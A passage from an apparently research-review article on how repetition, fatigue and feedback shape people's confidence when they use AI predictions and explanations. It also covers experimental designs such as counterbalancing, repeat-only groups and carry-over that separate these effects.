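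This matters for the four clinicians who found explanations helpful and gave fewer confidence ratings in the middle of the scale. Someone who has already struggled with a scan may be less confident about it the next time, and more confident about an easy one, without seeing an explanation or learning the right answers. Practice can therefore produce selective confidence that researchers might mistake for an effect of the explanations.

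### Getting tired

Repetition also makes people tired or bored, which could affect their confidence in several ways. They may put less thought into each case, and in Paese's experiments, confidence was lower when people made less effort. They may also start giving every case the same convenient rating, which would leave average confidence unchanged but eliminate discrimination. Or their accuracy may fall without their noticing, so their confidence stays the same.

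Performance can fall quickly. In *Mental Fatigue Modulates Dynamic Adaptation to Perceptual Demand in Speeded Detection*, a 2011 experiment, 37 people spent 24 minutes trying to detect signals of high or low intensity. Their sensitivity fell over time, especially for the weaker signals, and they reported more strain afterward (22.4 on a questionnaire, up from 18.9). If people's confidence doesn't fall too, they will become overconfident even if they feel no surer than before.

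*Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, a 2025 experiment, examines performance and metacognition in people looking for undersea threats. "Dissociable" means that the effects can be separated. People's discrimination, measured by AUC, was between 0.71 and 0.78 in every session. At baseline, the data were about five times as likely if an automatic aid that cued targets made no difference to discrimination as if it made one.

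The dot game gives a rough picture of confidence within a single session. Among more than 3,000 people who answered 100 questions, confidence fell sharply over the first 20 and then very slightly over the remaining 80. Fatigue may have contributed, but the images were also getting harder and accuracy was falling, which was enough to justify lower confidence. Players' estimates of their overall performance rose slightly after the first round even as their confidence in individual answers fell, so a researcher who asked only one of these questions could have reported a rise or a fall, depending on which one they asked.

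The closest evidence from AI users comes from eye care. Carmichael, Costanza and colleagues (2024), in *Diagnostic decisions of specialist optometrists exposed to ambiguous deep-learning outputs*, gave 30 optometrists 30 cases of suspected retinal disease in three sets of ten. One set had no AI output, one had the AI's diagnosis, and one had the diagnosis plus a colored overlay marking features of the scan. Three groups saw these displays in different orders, so the researchers could separate the effect of a display from the effect of its place in the sequence. The optometrists took a median of about 45 minutes to finish.

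Optometrists agreed with the reference diagnosis, made by an ophthalmologist who had examined the patient, more often in the first set they saw than in the third (p = 0.041). Order had no significant effect on their confidence (p = 0.360). Their rate of agreement with the AI stayed about the same (p = 0.816), so they don't seem to have relied on it more as the session went on.

Fatigue would explain the drop in agreement, and if confidence stayed the same while agreement fell, the optometrists were becoming too sure. But the overall effect of order was borderline (p = 0.049), and the researchers don't attribute it to fatigue. Completion times ranged from 16 minutes to three hours, so some optometrists seem to have been doing other things at the same time.

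Earlier cases may also have influenced the optometrists. They did worse on the cases without AI when those came third than when they came first (p = 0.035). By then they had worked through 20 cases with AI output, including overlays that marked tiny abnormalities of no clinical importance. They may have started to look for such abnormalities and diagnose disease in healthy eyes, in which case their worse performance would be a lasting effect of the AI rather than a result of tiredness.

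The flat confidence ratings could mean that neither practice nor fatigue affected confidence, or that practice raised it while fatigue lowered it by a similar amount. If explanations always come in the last round, fatigue could also hide an improvement in accuracy. The explanations would then appear to have made people more confident but no more accurate, even if they had helped.

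## Whether repeated use teaches people when to trust their answers

People learn when to be sure through practice, although repetition has so far mostly appeared to give them confidence they haven't earned. A sonographer who estimates age from hundreds of scans and finds out the true age each time can learn which images they tend to misjudge and which kinds of explanation tend to accompany bad predictions.

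This kind of learning depends on feedback. Without it, users can only see how often the AI agrees with them, which is a poor substitute. Suppose a user is right on 70% of yes/no questions, the AI is right on 80%, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree on 38% of the questions, and the AI will be right on 63% of those, so a user who treats each disagreement as the AI's mistake will usually be wrong.

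### Learning what an AI's confidence is worth

People can quickly learn when to trust an AI's answers if they get feedback. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) showed 200 people 50 short animations of colored dots. After each one, participants saw an AI's answer about which color had the most dots and its confidence in that answer, then judged whether the answer was right. They were told immediately whether their judgment was correct.

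The animations didn't help participants, because each color had the same number of dots. The AI was right half the time, so participants could do well only by using its stated confidence. The researchers randomly assigned participants to four versions of the AI. The second column of the table gives each version's typical confidence, calculated from the distributions that Li and Steyvers describe.

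| Version of the AI | Typical confidence when right / wrong | Correct judgments, trials 1–10 | Correct judgments, trials 41–50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 73% / 27% | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 88% / 50% | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 50% / 12% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 27% / 73% | 42% | 69% |

People learned to adjust for an AI that was overconfident or underconfident. Those who saw the overconfident version accepted 62% of its wrong answers at first but only 19% by the end. The version with reversed confidence was much harder to learn, because high confidence meant the AI was probably wrong. In that group, 44% failed to learn, meaning they correctly judged no more than 60% of the last 20 answers. Fewer than 15% failed in the other groups.

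However, the task was much easier than judging a real system. In the ordinary version, answers shown with 60% confidence were right about 96% of the time and those shown with 40% confidence about 4% of the time, so participants mostly had to find the cutoff between the two. Real confidence scores separate right and wrong answers far less sharply, so people would probably need many more cases to learn what they mean.

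### How the learning might work

Li and Steyvers built a model of this learning. It has two quantities that change with experience: baseline trust (b), which is a person's general tendency to believe the AI, and sensitivity (w), which is how strongly they respond to its stated confidence. Each trial has four steps:

1. The person sees the AI's confidence, c. The model converts it to log-odds, log(c / (1 − c)), which is 0 at 50%, positive above 50% and negative below it.
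2. The person forms an estimate, v, of the probability that the AI is right:

   log(v / (1 − v)) = b + w × log(c / (1 − c))

3. The person learns whether the AI was right (g = 1) or wrong (g = 0). The difference between this outcome and their estimate is the prediction error, δ = g − v.
4. Both quantities change in proportion to the error:

   new b = b + α × δ

   new w = w + α′ × δ × log(c / (1 − c))

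The learning rates α and α′ determine how much a person changes after each error. Each person has separate rates for right and wrong AI answers.

Someone with b = 0 and w = 1 would take the AI's confidence at face value. Participants started with an average b of 0.60 and w of 0.69, so they would have treated a stated confidence of 80% as an 83% chance of being right. If that answer was wrong, δ would be −0.83. With the average learning rates in the overconfident group, b would then fall to 0.22 and w to 0.63, and the person would treat the next "80%" as a 75% chance.

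By the last trial, average baseline trust had fallen to −1.9 with the overconfident AI and risen to 2.5 with the underconfident one. Sensitivity to the AI's confidence had risen to between 2.7 and 2.9 in every group except the reversed one, where high confidence signaled a wrong answer. The people in that group who learned this ended with a sensitivity of −2.15, so they treated high confidence as a warning. Those who didn't learn it ended at 0.01, which means they had only stopped treating high confidence as a sign of a right answer.

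In the model, people who failed to learn had much lower learning rates for sensitivity. This describes the difference more than it explains it, because the researchers estimated the rates from the same judgments they used to decide who had learned.

The model is useful for thinking about explanations because it separates two changes that we can't distinguish from average confidence alone. A rise in b makes a person surer of every prediction, as reassurance would, while a rise in w makes them surer of some and less sure of others.

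But participants in this experiment saw no explanations, gave no answers of their own and never rated their confidence. Users might learn in the same way what a misplaced heatmap or a weak argument means, but the experiment didn't test this, and both are harder to interpret than a percentage.

### When nobody reveals the right answers

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, compared learning with and without feedback when the AI argued for its answers. Participants answered 30 questions on topics such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an adviser, usually a language model. The researchers told the model which answer to defend, making it always right, always wrong or right half the time in the first four conversations.

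When participants learned the right answer after each conversation, accurate advisers persuaded them 67% of the time and inaccurate ones 21%. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, and the researchers concluded that the two were about equally persuasive. People generally trusted the adviser at first and became more skeptical only when they saw evidence of its mistakes.

Arguing for the truth made advisers more persuasive only when participants had been very confident in their first answer. This is evidence against the idea that users can spot a bad adviser just by reading its reasons, at least when a language model is trying to persuade them.

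Even with feedback, people could become much surer without becoming more accurate. In the first experiment, 123 students got feedback after every conversation. In the last conversation, which was about one of the questions they had been least sure of, their average confidence rose from 21% to 76%, on a scale where 0% meant a pure guess, while their accuracy went from 51% to 47%. Part of the rise was expected, because ratings chosen for being unusually low tend to be higher the next time. But the adviser persuaded 61% of the students who had just seen it give four wrong answers in a row.

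Feedback made a clearer difference to confidence in a study of AI-written text. In *Learning to detect AI texts and learning the limits*, Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025) showed 254 Czech speakers 17 pairs of short passages and asked which passage in each pair a person had written. Participants rated their confidence from 1 to 7. The researchers randomly assigned them to get feedback after every pair or only at the end.

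People who got feedback were right 65.1% of the time, compared with 55.4% for those who didn't. Accuracy rose during the task for people who got feedback, but practice without feedback led to no measurable improvement.

The people without feedback made the most mistakes when they were most certain. When they gave the highest confidence rating, they were right less than half the time, which is worse than chance. They seem to have been applying mistaken ideas about AI writing, such as that it is stiff, formal and hard to read. A passage that fitted these ideas made them feel sure, and nothing corrected them. Several people were wrong on most pairs, probably because they stuck to a bad strategy.

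This pattern disappeared with feedback. Milička and colleagues analyzed the two groups separately, but their published estimates of the link between confidence and accuracy differ by about 3.2 standard errors, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. It is less certain that confidence became a good guide to accuracy, because the link in the feedback group was positive but not quite significant (p = 0.086) after the researchers adjusted for other factors.

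None of this would have shown up in average confidence, which was 4.2 with feedback and 4.3 without. Confidence also didn't rise steadily over the session in either group, which is further evidence that repeating a task doesn't always make people surer.

### Confidence that moves toward the AI's

Without feedback, people may base their confidence on how sure the AI seems. In the income-prediction experiment by Li and colleagues, 270 people judged 40 cases alone, 40 with an AI and another 40 alone. The AI was right on 80% of its cases, and its average confidence was 80.4%. People working alone were right about 64% of the time.

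Li and colleagues measured the gap between each person's average confidence in their own answers and the AI's average confidence. The gap shrank when the AI appeared. It widened a little after the AI was gone but stayed smaller than at the start. They concluded that people's confidence had aligned with the AI's and stayed that way.

Half the participants got feedback after every case, and their confidence changed less. By the final stage, the gap in this group was no longer significantly smaller than at the start (p = 0.092). The researchers think feedback reminded people of their own accuracy, which was well below 80% for most.

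A person who is right 64% of the time on their own becomes more overconfident as their confidence in those answers rises toward the AI's level of about 80%. But participants who used the AI as an adviser agreed with it in 88% of their final answers, so confidence close to 80% in those answers was reasonable. Their average gap between confidence and accuracy was 3.0 points for final answers and 7.9 points for first answers.

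But repetition could explain much of the apparent alignment. During the AI stage, 245 of the 270 participants were less confident than the AI on average. For these people, anything that raised their confidence, including getting used to the task, would have narrowed the gap. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't separate alignment from other causes of rising confidence.

No group in the experiment judged all 120 cases without AI, so the results can't show how much confidence rises from practice alone. All six groups saw the AI's predictions and confidence in the middle stage. They differed in whether they got feedback and in whether the AI was an adviser, equal partner or decision-maker.

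One of the researchers' two arguments against other explanations is that average accuracy didn't change significantly across the stages (p = 0.874), which they treat as preliminary evidence against a learning effect. Flat accuracy does suggest that people didn't get better at predicting incomes, but it doesn't show whether they grew more comfortable with the slider, the profiles or their own judgment. If confidence rises with repetition while skill stays the same, accuracy will be flat, as it was in this experiment.

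Their other argument is stronger. Some people who started out more confident than the AI became less confident, which practice wouldn't normally cause. Very high averages tend to fall when measured again, but this effect should be small because average confidence is usually stable. However, only 25 people were more confident than the AI in the middle stage, so this evidence comes from a small part of the sample.

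The gap widened in the last stage, which also suggests that the AI had an effect, since growing comfort with the task should have kept raising confidence. But the cases differed from stage to stage and the researchers didn't match them for difficulty, so the last 40 cases may have felt harder.

The effect of feedback is also ambiguous, because feedback could have weakened the AI's influence or kept people from growing more confident through repetition.

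*Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) reports an experiment that did include people who worked without AI throughout. Participants planned four events. Some got advice from generative AI on the second and third, but everyone planned the first and fourth without it. Participants' confidence in their own planning fell slightly from the first event to the fourth (p = 0.011), and advice made no difference to the fall (p = 0.997). So repetition can lower confidence, and using an AI doesn't always have a lasting effect on it. However, two rounds of advice is very little exposure compared with 40 cases that each came with a confidence score.

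### Becoming surer without feedback

Confidence that rises without feedback can improve average calibration if people start out too unsure. In *Metacognitive training facilitates optimal cognitive offloading*, Ngai and Gilbert (2026) studied when people rely on reminders instead of memory, which psychologists call cognitive offloading. Participants dragged numbered circles off a screen in order. Some circles briefly showed a color that indicated which side to drag them to when their turn came.

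In the first experiment, 164 people did five practice rounds. Half of them predicted their score before each round, then saw their actual score and whether they had overestimated, underestimated or accurately estimated their memory. The other half just practiced. Before and after the main task, everyone estimated what percentage of the special circles they could get right from memory.

People who only practiced, and were never told their scores, underestimated themselves by an average of 17.9 percentage points before the main task and 6.4 points after it. Among people who received feedback, the average underestimate fell from 11.1 to 6.1 points, so the two groups ended up with almost the same average bias.

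That similarity is misleading, because overestimates and underestimates cancel out. When the researchers ignored the direction of the errors, people without feedback were still off by an average of 16.2 points at the end, compared with 11.4 for those with feedback.

The second experiment, with 416 people, shows the same problem more clearly. It had four groups, each with one more element of training than the last. In the table, a negative bias means underconfidence, and the error is the average distance, in either direction, between a person's estimate and their actual score. Each cell gives the figure before and after the main task.

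| Training during practice | Confidence | Bias, in points | Error, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.5% / 62.0% | −5.5 / −2.0 | 25.4 / 22.1 |
| Predictions only | 55.5% / 65.0% | −13.1 / −3.6 | 28.2 / 18.8 |
| Predictions and scores | 58.4% / 59.4% | −9.5 / −8.6 | 17.5 / 16.4 |
| Predictions, scores and a statement of over- or underconfidence | 55.2% / 56.4% | −11.6 / −10.4 | 19.4 / 16.7 |

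The group with no training had the smallest bias at the end but also the largest error. Making predictions before the main task didn't help unless people also saw their scores. Also telling them whether they had been over- or underconfident made no significant difference.

Confidence also rose more in the two groups that never saw their scores (by 3.5 and 9.5 points) than in the groups that did (by about 1 point), as one would expect if familiarity makes people surer and feedback keeps their confidence closer to their results. But the researchers didn't set out to test that comparison.

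Participants who got no feedback may still have picked up useful information, because someone who reaches a circle and can't remember its color knows they have forgotten it. A clinician who misjudges a scan usually gets no such signal, so these results may overstate how useful practice without feedback would be for many AI users. Participants also estimated their overall scores instead of rating each answer, so the experiments can't show whether they got better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones.

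### Training people to rate their own confidence

Teaching people to tell their right answers from their wrong ones may be harder than correcting their overall confidence. The most promising evidence comes from *Domain-General Enhancements of Metacognitive Ability Through Adaptive Training* (Carpenter, Sherman and colleagues, 2019), in which 61 people judged which of two images was brighter and rated their confidence from 1 to 4. They completed an initial session, eight training sessions of 270 judgments each, and a final test.

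During training, one group earned points for confidence ratings that matched their accuracy, scored as one minus the Brier score. A control group earned points for managing harder images. The program adjusted the difficulty to keep everyone right about 75% of the time, so the confidence ratings couldn't improve just because people answered more accurately.

Calibration scores rose in the group that got feedback on confidence and fell in the control group. The feedback group also improved on a measure of discrimination that adjusts for task difficulty (p = 0.011 for the difference between the groups). Their calibration scores also improved on a memory task they hadn't trained on, though it was unclear whether their discrimination did. If these results hold up, feedback on confidence could be a general way to teach people when to trust themselves.

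Average confidence in the trained group jumped in the first training session. Rouy, de Gardelle and colleagues (2022), in *Metacognitive Improvement*, suspected a cause other than training, noting that people earned no points in the initial session and that the meaning of the confidence scale changed afterward.

At first, Carpenter and colleagues had labeled a rating of 1 simply as "very low confidence". With two possible answers, most people would take this to mean a 50–50 guess. In training, the points system used this formula instead:

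probability of being right = (rating − 1) / 3

A rating of 1 now meant certainly wrong, and ratings of 2, 3 and 4 meant a 33%, 67% and 100% chance of being right. A person who was guessing would earn the most points on average by answering 2 or 3. People who understood the new rule had to give higher ratings even if they felt no surer than before. Rouy and colleagues argue that such a shift could also make discrimination look better than it is.

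In a reanalysis of the original data, almost all of the improvement came between the initial session and the first training session. After that, the trained group did not improve significantly more than the control group (p = 0.49 between the first and last training sessions). Real learning should have built up over the 2,160 training judgments.

The researchers also repeated the experiment with points in every session and a scale that always ran from 50% to 100%. The data were about six times as likely if training had no effect on discrimination as if it had one. The new experiment had only 18 people, although the researchers had planned to stop once the evidence was strong enough in either direction. They also reused the control group from the original study. The result is a good reason to doubt the original finding, but it doesn't prove that such training can't work.

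Rouy and colleagues' results also suggest that rewards can affect confidence directly. Average confidence in their experiment was about as high as in the original trained group, even though their scale gave people no reason to avoid low ratings. The researchers are cautious about comparing ratings across studies. But if points for accurate ratings make people report more confidence, a study that changes the payment between rounds could produce a rise in confidence not caused by practice or explanations.

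### Why feedback is often missing or ineffective

Most AI users get far less feedback than the people in these experiments. Jones and colleagues note that people usually ask language models about things they don't already know, which makes mistakes hard for them to notice. The consequences of financial or dietary advice may take years to appear. Even then, the cause may be unclear, because a job application can fail for many reasons besides bad advice. Some questions, such as why a historical event happened, never get a definite answer.

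Users who do get feedback may not act on it. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) distinguishes three ways feedback can fail. People's stated beliefs about an AI may not change, may change in the right direction but not by enough, or may change while people go on relying on the AI as before. In the third case, a user could say that a system is often wrong and still follow its next prediction.

Stated beliefs may also stay the same because people are tired of being asked. *The Belief Update Gate* lists fatigue from repeated questions among several possible reasons why later feedback has less effect. Someone who has rated their confidence 50 times may give the same number again out of habit, even if they have learned something about when the AI is wrong.

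## How study designs separate explanation, practice and fatigue

Explanations, practice and fatigue can all change confidence in the same study. To separate their effects, researchers need some participants to see explanations early or to reach the later rounds without them. A fixed-order study has neither group, because every participant goes through the conditions in the same order, usually with explanations last.

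### What a fixed order leaves unknown

In the ultrasound study by Nicolson and colleagues, average confidence was 3.18 when clinicians worked alone, 3.33 with predictions, and 3.39 with predictions and explanations. Let p be the effect of predictions, e the effect of adding explanations, and s the effect of each repetition. If these effects simply add up, then:

p + s = 3.33 − 3.18 = 0.15

e + s = 3.39 − 3.33 = 0.06

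With three unknowns and only two equations, any number of answers will fit. Here are three of them:

| Repetition (s) | Predictions (p) | Explanations (e) | What would have happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.15 | 0.06 | Explanations raised confidence and repetition did nothing |
| 0.06 | 0.09 | 0 | Repetition caused the whole rise in the last stage |
| 0.10 | 0.05 | −0.04 | Explanations lowered confidence, but repetition hid the fall |

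A bigger sample would not isolate e. With 10,000 clinicians the three averages would be more precise, but there would still be only two equations. A small p-value for the last stage doesn't isolate e either, because it is evidence about the sum e + s.

Even this algebra works only if the second repetition has the same effect as the first, and much of a practice effect may come early. Also, s is a net figure, so a value of 0.02 could mean that practice added 0.05 and fatigue took away 0.03.

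An estimate of s from another study can narrow the range for e. If each repetition added between zero and 0.03 points, as it probably did in the dot game that Fox and colleagues studied, e would lie between 0.03 and 0.06. This range is only an educated guess because the tasks are so different.

Fixed orders are still common. In *Evaluating Frontline Health Workers’ Responses to Patient Inquiries*, Munnee, Malumi and colleagues (2026) had 36 health workers in Lagos answer 15 patient questions on their own and then again with ChatGPT. A panel of clinicians preferred the second set of answers. The researchers acknowledge that the workers had become familiar with the questions, and that their first answers or tiredness may have influenced the second set.

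Other researchers choose a fixed order on purpose. In *From Overload to Convergence* (2026), a study of negotiation with an AI, everyone negotiated without a visual aid before using one. The researchers argue that people who have seen the aid's strategic insights can't go back to a true baseline. That worry is reasonable, and the fixed order does protect the baseline, but everyone had already practiced by the time they used the aid, so practice could explain part of any benefit.

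Returning participants to an earlier condition is one way to separate the effects of explanation and repetition. Suppose the clinicians had completed a fourth stage with predictions only. Removing the explanations would change confidence by −e, and the extra repetition would add s. If average confidence fell from 3.39 to 3.34, then s − e = −0.05. Combined with e + s = 0.06, this gives e = 0.055 and s = 0.005. If average confidence rose to 3.44 instead, e would be 0.005 and s would be 0.055.

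*AI workflow external validation and development in eye disease diagnosis* (2025) describes a study in which 24 clinicians went through four rounds, a month apart, alternating between working alone and working with AI. The study measured accuracy and time, not confidence. This design can separate the AI's effect from practice only if each repetition has the same effect and the AI's influence ends when clinicians stop using it.

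### Separate groups and a group that only repeats

Random assignment to separate groups avoids the problem of order. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) assigned 40 people to each of eight groups in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*. Each group worked on one of two prediction tasks and saw either predictions alone or predictions with one of three styles of explanation. Everyone did six practice cases and 20 test cases, so people who saw explanations had no more practice than people who didn't.

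Separate groups with and without explanations may still differ in fatigue, because explanations take time to read. If reading them tires people, researchers should count that fatigue as part of the explanations' effect in real use, but it could hide a benefit from their content.

The main drawback is the number of people needed. Some people habitually give higher ratings than others, and random assignment rarely divides them evenly between groups. Suppose people's average ratings have a standard deviation of 0.6. Researchers would need about 1,600 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.06. If they also measured everyone's confidence beforehand, and it had a correlation of 0.9 with later confidence, they would need about 300 per group.

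A repeat-only group uses this idea to correct for practice. Everyone first completes a round with predictions only. The researchers then randomly choose half the participants to get explanations in the second round, while the other half do another round with predictions only. Here is an invented result:

| Second round | Confidence in round 1 | Confidence in round 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions and explanations | 3.33 | 3.39 | 0.06 |
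| Predictions only | 3.33 | 3.38 | 0.05 |

Most of the rise would have happened without explanations. The estimated effect of explanations is the difference between the changes, 0.06 − 0.05 = 0.01.

If each group had 50 people and individual changes had a standard deviation of 0.2, the 95% confidence interval for that estimate would run from −0.07 to 0.09. The study would then show that repetition could account for the rise, but it wouldn't rule out an effect of 0.06.

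In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Riedl and Weidmann (2026) analyzed data from 667 people who answered questions in math, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then with a language model. To check whether the order mattered, they added data from people who had completed two phases alone. They concluded that the fixed order had, if anything, made the AI look slightly less helpful than it was, which would happen if fatigue outweighed practice. But they measured accuracy, and confidence may rise with repetition even when accuracy falls.

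A repeat-only group, which sees predictions without explanations, shows the combined effect of practice and fatigue but not how much each contributes. Adding a group that sees placebic explanations, which contain no useful information, lets researchers separate the effect of an explanation's content from the effect of its presence. Suppose confidence rose by 0.05 in the repeat-only group, 0.12 with placebic explanations and 0.15 with real ones. Repetition would account for 0.05, the presence of an explanation for 0.07, and its content for 0.03. Attributing the 0.03 to content assumes that both kinds of explanation take about as long to read.

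### Changing the order

Counterbalancing means giving different people the conditions in different orders. Half see predictions alone in the first round and explanations in the second, while the other half start with explanations. Between the rounds, confidence changes as follows:

predictions first: s + e

explanations first: s − e

The effect of explanations, e, is half the difference between the two groups' changes in confidence, and the effect of repetition, s, is half the sum of those changes. If confidence rises by 0.06 in the first group and 0.04 in the second, e is 0.01 and s is 0.05.

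Because everyone sees both displays, differences in how highly people rate themselves matter little. Counterbalancing also estimates e more precisely than a repeat-only group does. With 50 people in each order, and individual changes that again have a standard deviation of 0.2, the margin of error would be half as large.

With three conditions, researchers often use a Latin square, such as the orders ABC, BCA and CAB. Each condition appears once in each position, but B directly follows A twice, while A never directly follows B. A Williams design also balances which condition follows which, but requires all six possible orders for three conditions. *When Should Users Check?* (2025), a study of how often people should check an AI agent's work, used a Williams design for its three types of task.

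Kyrimi, Mossadegh and colleagues (2020), in *An Incremental Explanation of Inference in Bayesian Networks for Increasing Model Trustworthiness*, tested explanations with 16 clinicians and ten cases. Their model was a Bayesian network, a set of variables linked by probabilities, that estimated how likely an injured patient was to develop coagulopathy, a disorder in which the blood doesn't clot properly. The explanation listed the facts that raised the estimate, such as bleeding in the chest, and those that lowered it, such as the absence of a broken long bone. More detailed levels showed how these facts affected the estimate through conditions that weren't measured directly, such as how much oxygen was reaching the tissues.

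The researchers divided the cases into two sets of similar complexity, X and Y, and the clinicians into two groups of similar expertise:

| | Cases in set X | Cases in set Y |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | Prediction | Prediction and explanation |
| Group B | Prediction and explanation | Prediction |

They also randomized whether each clinician saw the set with explanations first or second.

This crossover cancels out differences between the sets of cases. Suppose explanations raise ratings by e, and the cases in set Y are easier, which raises ratings by d. Group A sees set Y with explanations, so its ratings will be e + d higher with explanations than without. Group B sees set Y without explanations, so its ratings will be e − d higher. The average of the two differences is e.

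Clinicians' trust in the predictions, rated from 1 to 7, did not differ significantly with and without explanations (p = 0.82). For each case, the test compared a clinician who had seen the explanation with a matched clinician who had not. It did not use an advantage of the design, which let the researchers compare each clinician with themselves. It also treated the 80 comparisons as independent, although they came from only eight pairs of clinicians.

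The crossover does not control for order in another result from the same study. Clinicians assessed every case before they saw the model's prediction and again afterward, and their assessments changed significantly (p = 0.003). Some of that change could come from considering the case a second time, since no clinicians reassessed cases without the model's help.

The study also can't show whether explanations help people judge when to be sure. Kyrimi and colleagues measured trust in the model, not clinicians' confidence in their own assessments. They used only cases that the model got right, so the clinicians had no wrong predictions to catch.

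### Carry-over between conditions

Counterbalancing can fail if the first display people see has a lasting effect other than practice, which is called carry-over. For example, a clinician who has studied heatmaps may have learned which scans the system misreads, and can use that knowledge after the heatmaps are gone.

Let c be the carry-over from explanations into the next round. Confidence in the explanations-first group then changes by s + c − e, and half the difference between the groups is e − c/2. If e is 0.04 and c is 0.03, researchers will estimate the effect of explanations at 0.025. Carry-over can also inflate the estimate. If losing the explanations leaves people less sure than if they had never seen them, c might be −0.03, and the estimate would be 0.055.

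Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments*, derive the general rule for two conditions:

estimate from both rounds = true effect + δ/2

Here δ is the average carry-over when the comparison condition comes first, minus the average carry-over when the treatment comes first. Carry-over doesn't bias the comparison if it is equal in both orders, which is why ordinary practice effects cancel out. With explanations, it is likely to be unequal, because people can learn things about a system from its explanations that they can't learn from its predictions.

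Researchers often test for carry-over and combine the rounds if the result isn't significant. Liu and Zhang show that, under mild conditions, this test is less likely to detect carry-over than the first round alone is to detect a treatment effect of the same size. They illustrate this with a survey of about 450 people, who rated their support for government spending on "welfare" and on "assistance to the poor". The wording made a difference of 0.28 points on a three-point scale. Liu and Zhang then created artificial carry-over by subtracting 0.20 points from the second answers in one of the two question orders. This biased the combined estimate by 0.10 points, but the test result was still not significant.

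They recommend that researchers argue in advance for why carry-over should be equal, and report how unequal it would have to be to overturn their conclusion. For example, a difference in carry-over of 0.10 would produce an estimated effect of 0.05 even if the true effect were zero. Researchers can also compare the groups in the first round only, before anyone has seen another condition. This comparison is free of carry-over, but it is less precise and amounts to an experiment with separate groups.

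Researchers can also measure carry-over directly. In *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction* (2025), people worked with a simulated image-recognition model in two sessions. The model's accuracy in the first session varied by group, but in the second session everyone saw the same images in the same order, with a model that was right 60% of the time. Any systematic difference between groups in the second session must therefore have come from the first. Researchers could measure carry-over from explanations in the same way, by showing them to half the participants in the first session and to nobody in the second.

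### New cases and longer gaps

If people see new cases in each round, memory of particular cases can't raise their confidence, but they can still get used to the task, the display or the rating scale.

When a study uses new cases, one set may also be easier than another. Researchers can match the sets for difficulty, but it's safer to rotate them as well, so that every case appears equally often in every condition. *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026), a study of programmers reviewing code, did this with pairs of code snippets of similar length. Each participant reviewed one snippet with AI help and the other without, and the researchers varied which snippet came with help. In *When Should Users Check?*, paired tasks had the same structure but different content, such as shopping for office supplies and for fitness equipment.

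If there are too few cases for this, researchers can leave a gap between sessions, such as the day or more in the ultrasound study. A gap lets people rest and forget particular cases, but they may keep their skill and ease with the task. Longer gaps also give them time to gain other experience or drop out of the study.

It is hard to know how long the gap between sessions should be. Brunyé, Konold and colleagues asked whether, after nine to 39 months, pathologists would still review a biopsy faster, feel more confident and find it less difficult because they had seen it before. A day is very short by comparison. Researchers can check whether a gap was long enough by mixing some new cases into the last session and seeing whether people are more confident about the old ones, as Odinot did with questions about a video.

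### Two ratings on one case

Researchers can also ask people to rate their confidence twice on each case, once after the prediction and again after the explanation. Because both ratings are for the same case, people have had the same practice on earlier cases each time. Similar designs are common in research on AI advice. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) classified 370 results from experiments with people and AI. In 114 of them, people answered alone before they could revise their answer with the AI's help, and in 236 they saw its output while deciding.

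This design does not remove the effect of a second look, which could explain why confidence rose in the visual-puzzle study by Cohen and colleagues. People may also change their rating because they think they're supposed to when new information appears, or keep their first rating to seem consistent.

Researchers could measure the effect of a second look by randomly choosing some cases in which the second screen repeats the prediction without an explanation. If confidence rises by 0.20 after explanations and by 0.15 after the repeated prediction, explanations account for the 0.05 difference.

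*What's the control in studies measuring the effect of computer aided detection* compared this within-case design with a crossover, using software that marks suspicious areas on medical images. Readers working without the software did slightly better in the within-case design, but the software's estimated benefit was similar in both designs, and the within-case estimate was more precise. This is reassuring for studies of accuracy, but confidence could be more sensitive to a second look, because people can feel surer without changing their answer.

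### An eye-screening study with three tasks

*An inherently interpretable AI model improves screening speed and accuracy* (Djoumessi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested AI predictions and explanations in screening for diabetic retinopathy, a retinal disease caused by diabetes. Six ophthalmologists, three of whom co-wrote the paper, judged 60 images in each of three tasks. In task 1 they worked alone, in task 2 they saw the AI's prediction and its confidence, and in task 3 they also saw up to 12 boxes around the areas that contributed most to the prediction. By design, the AI was right on 75% of the images.

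| | Task 1: alone | Task 2: predictions | Task 3: predictions and explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 61.1% | 75.8% | 78.6% |
| Right answers on mild disease | 48.3% | 61.7% | 73.3% |
| Average confidence (1–5) | 3.8 | 3.7 | 3.6 |
| Time per image | 15.2 seconds | 15.9 seconds | 11.7 seconds |

The paper numbers the tasks from 1 to 3 and doesn't mention randomizing their order or leaving a gap between them. It also doesn't make clear whether the ophthalmologists saw the same 60 images in each task. If they did the tasks in numerical order, the study has the same problem as the ultrasound study, even though confidence changed in the opposite direction.

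None of the differences in confidence was significant, though the fall from task 1 to task 3 came close (p = 0.054). If the fall of 0.1 between tasks 2 and 3 is real, e + s = −0.1. The ophthalmologists may have become more cautious because of the explanations, or they may have been getting tired. If repetition raised confidence by 0.05, the explanations must have lowered it by 0.15.

The researchers attribute the faster screening to the explanations. The boxes could well have saved time by showing people where to look, but practice, fatigue or familiar images could also have made people faster. Accuracy didn't fall in task 3, which counts against fatigue, although the explanations could have made up for a loss of attention.

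Djoumessi and colleagues also analyzed the answers without allowing for differences between ophthalmologists or between images. Each task produced 360 answers, but they came from only six people, so the p-values are probably too small. The third task may really have been the fastest (p < 0.0001), but the study can't show why.

### Signs of fatigue in the data

Fatigue can hide other effects or be mistaken for them, so researchers should look for it directly. Three signs of fatigue are easy to check for, but each can have other causes.

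| Sign | Other possible cause | Useful check |
|---|---|---|
| Answers get faster | Practice, or familiar cases | See whether accuracy falls too |
| Accuracy falls | The later cases are harder | Give each person the cases in a different random order |
| A person keeps giving the same rating | They have always favored that rating | Compare their early and late ratings |

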